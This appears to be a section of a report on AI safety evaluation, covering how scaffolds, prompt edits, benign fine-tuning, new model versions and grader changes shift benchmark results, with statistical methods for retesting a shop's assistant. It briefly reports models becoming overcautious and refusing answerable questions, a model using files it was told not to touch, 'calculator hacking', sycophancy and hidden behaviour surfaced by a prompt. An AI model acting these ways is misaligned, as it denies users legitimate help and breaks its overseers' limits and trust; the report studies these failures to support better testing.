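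After exclusions, such as empty replies, 60,112 scored answers remained. The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as negligible, and ReAct and multi-agent were both within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

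The table shows the change for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

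The same scaffold can affect different models in opposite ways, so a developer who tests the model and the scaffold separately and adds up the results can be badly wrong. On the sycophancy questions, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models tested rose by only 0.4 points.

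Averages also hide large changes in results under the other scaffolds. The multi-agent scaffold lost only 0.8 points overall, but its accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

### Answer options that went missing

Most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and much of the loss with map-reduce seems to have occurred because the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras recorded the text passed between the steps in 150 runs. Half of the original questions contained recognisable options, but almost none of the parts did: 0 of 150 first parts, 3 of 148 second parts and 5 of 125 third parts. Only the final step, which combined the answers, had the full question again.

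To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every part and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce once the options were restored, which recovers 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain only part of the drop.

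The shop could make the same mistake without multiple-choice questions. If a scaffold splits a customer's message and sends one copy of the model only the question "When does the shop offer store credit?", that copy's input doesn't mention that the kettle is broken. Its answer may be true in general but misleading for this customer.

The format of a question affects the results even without a scaffold that splits the question up. In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple-choice and in their own words. The table shows the share of safe answers or, for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of correct answers.

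| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The change of format also altered the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, while Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic when answering in its own words. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the written ones. Either way, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how sycophantic an assistant will be when it writes to customers in sentences.

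Several limits affect how far the study's numbers carry over. Gringras built simple versions of the scaffolds, and commercial versions may behave differently. The map-reduce scaffold in LangChain, a popular toolkit, shows every worker the original question, and it lost 4 points on 50 questions where Gringras's version lost 28. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also built much of the test software, but map-reduce still loses 5.6 points when Opus's results are left out. The overall loss of 7.3 points also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the score on harmful and harmless requests by 8.4, so a different mix could have produced a much larger loss or none.

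### Small edits to the wording

Gringras also varied a scaffold's instructions to look for bias, from minimal to aggressive, while keeping the same four model calls. The minimal version changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points for every model. The aggressive version lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious. When the passage contained the answer, they replied that it was unknown 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% when asked directly.

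A similar instruction to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, with the largest gain, 18.7 points, for Llama 4. So an edit can improve one property and harm another. If the shop told its assistant never to overstate a customer's rights, the assistant might start denying rights that customers have. The shop would miss this if it reran only the tests for the problem that prompted the edit.

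An edit may also interact with something in the model that nobody knows about. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt that only asked for answers as Python strings brought out bad behaviour that training had left hidden.

Grok's false claims in 2025 began and ended with the edit to its system prompt, which shows how a change of wording can affect a product in use. The edit was unauthorised, so a rule that staff must test every new prompt would not have been enough without enforcement, which a scaffold can provide. The shop could store a fingerprint of each tested prompt, a short code computed from its text, and have the scaffold start only if the prompt's fingerprint is on the list. This guarantees that every prompt that runs has been tested, as long as the person who edits prompts can't also edit the list.

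The shop can treat its own code the same way. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the shop has to request a fixed version and trust the supplier not to change it.

### Training on harmless data

A business may fine-tune a model on its own records, for example to teach it the company's tone and product names. This changes the weights and can weaken the model's refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem exists only in the new version of the model. The original developer's tests therefore won't show it, and the company that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find it.

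In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, translated into nine languages. Using repeated runs and different settings, they compared how often each of 357 models complied with 440 harmful requests. Gemma-3 1B often complied with twice as many requests as before, while Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied with fewer, perhaps because the training had damaged it.

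Testing in only one language could miss the problem completely. When Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested Gemma-3 4B in English, its behavior barely changed. When they did both in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably reveal such changes, so a developer can't assume that a model's safety is unchanged because its capability score is.

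Published models show a similar spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public variants of Llama-3.2 1B with the official chat version. On a combined safety score, the variants were 4.9 points lower on average, ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. This average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because it includes the base model, which had no chat training and showed the largest drop. Without the base model, the average drop is 3.1 points, and the group still includes a variant deliberately altered to refuse less. A group based on Qwen3 1.7B showed no average drop in safety.

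### When the measuring tool changes too

These studies depend on automatic judges, which may treat the old and new models differently. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on five harmless datasets and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions had learned the format so well that they answered harmful questions with a single letter or word. One such judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

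The results also depended on when the models were tested. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Researchers who stopped after one pass would have reported a decline that mostly disappeared later.

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. It then gave the model 291 harmful requests, used a guard model to label the answers, and had people check the guard's results. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when Korean was left out of the training data. A company that tested only in English, or only in the languages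 it trained on, could have missed the change.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the three training runs without knowing which version had written them. The guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points for that run, while the readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% as much. One of the researchers had also read smaller samples of the answers and had not detected a rise. The guard's flag rate for Korean answers to harmless requests was also 5.5 points higher with the new model, so the guard was probably reacting partly to their style.

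Comparing two generators by a grader's flags assumes that the grader catches the same share of failures, $s$, and has the same false-alarm rate, $f$, for both. A harmless change looks dangerous if $f$ rises, and a dangerous change can look harmless if $s$ falls. The second error is worse for the shop. The shop can guard against both by having people grade a mixed, unlabelled sample of old and new replies.

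Training can also repair some of the damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of the original model's own refusals and added five copies of each to the training data. This reduced the rise in Korean more than a specialised training method did, but the model then refused harmless requests more often. The repaired model is another generator, so it needs its own test.

The figures above all come from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, although Han and Takahashi also tested a group with 27 billion. The tests mainly measure how models respond to harmful requests. None of the studies measured whether replies about refunds are accurate, which matters more to the shop. They do show that harmless training can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training, and that the size and direction of the change are hard to predict.

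### New versions of a model

A new version of a company's model can behave very differently from the old one. Suppose the old version uses files it was told not to touch in 36% of test scenarios, and the new version does so in 3%. Someone who judged the new version by the old result would overestimate how often it does this by a factor of 12.

In this example the old result is too pessimistic, but an old result can also be too optimistic. Calculator hacking, the fault that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT, became about three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The typical kind of misbehaviour changed less between releases than from week to week, so most old results may be a fair guide to the next version. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which ones are not.

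### What the EU's code allows

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can reuse earlier assessments. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and risks on the scale of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so it would not apply to the shop. Before releasing a model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and explains why the risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is useful because the developer has to decide what would invalidate a result before there is any pressure to keep it.

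The full text of the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires developers to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. Developers who change the model deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but they don't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

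Developers can save more work if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
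3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluation. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

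The second condition makes sense for risks that depend on ability, since a model that is unable to help design a weapon is unlikely to do so, whatever its tendencies. It would be a poor test for property B, because models in the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues became more willing to comply with harmful requests without becoming more capable. The third condition covers tendencies, but it counts only known differences, and a developer who runs few tests will know of few. The code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error.

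The code also requires developers to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will be used with. Gringras's results support this requirement, though developers can't anticipate every scaffold their customers will build.

### Full tests and cheaper comparisons

Gringras concludes that testing each configuration is a minimum requirement. The argument is that the effects of the model, prompt and scaffold can't simply be added together. A shop choosing among three models, four prompts and two scaffolds has 24 possible generators, and results for some of them don't reliably predict results for the others. But testing all 24 on 3,000 conversations each would mean reading 72,000. Even with a single model and scaffold, a shop that edited its prompt every week would have to read 156,000 conversations a year. At a minute each, that would take 2,600 hours, and staff might leave known faults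 in the prompt to avoid retesting it.

A cheaper option is to compare the new version with the old one on the same messages. Let $N$ be the share of conversations in which the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Then

$$R' \le R + N$$

To reuse the old result this way, the shop still has to measure $N$. By the rule of three, showing that $N$ is at most 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a new failure, as many as a full test.

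It can still save a lot of reading. Suppose the assistant answers questions about returns by choosing from statements that the shop's lawyers have approved. Experts have already graded the old version's choices in 3,000 conversations, and the new version makes the same choice in 2,940 of them. The experts need to read only the other 60. If those are all correct, the new version has a test with no errors on 3,000 conversations, for 2% of the reading. If the assistant wrote free text instead, almost every reply would be different, so a judge model would have to assess whether two replies give the same advice, and its mistakes would weaken the result.

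Reusing the same conversations to test several prompts gives a bad prompt more chances to pass by luck. If the shop writes 20 candidate prompts in advance and picks one that passes, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among all 20 to keep 95% confidence, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If staff keep rewriting the prompt in response to failures on those conversations, no such simple correction works, and the shop needs new conversations.

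A small test on fresh conversations is still worth running after every edit. If the failure rate jumped to 0.4%, a test of 500 conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one failure. If it rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 39%. Such a test is good at catching large increases but can miss a series of small ones. Ten updates that each added 0.05 percentage points would probably all pass, yet together they would mislead 50,000 more customers a year. The shop should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full test, as well as the one just before it.

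Automation makes it easier to rerun a whole test after a change. Goh and colleagues recommend testing an entire application through a single connection, as a user would reach it, so that developers can rerun the same test whatever they have changed inside. In a pilot with two chatbots, their benchmark had 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more that added attack techniques. Once such a test exists, rerunning it takes mainly computing time. People then need to check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts, particularly after a change to the model's weights.

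The amount of testing should depend on how much the change can affect. If the scaffold adds a paragraph only to gift-card conversations, testing those conversations is enough. After editing the prompt used in every customer's conversation, the shop should run the automated test and have people read a few hundred conversations. After switching to a new model, fine-tuning the model or changing the scaffold in a way that alters the model's input, the shop should repeat the full test in every language it serves.

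It can then release the new version to 1% of customers first, so that a bad version wouldn't reach the other 99%. In a week, the new version would handle about 1,900 conversations. If employees read them all and found nothing misleading, the failure rate would be at most about 0.16%, measured on real customers with the real tools.
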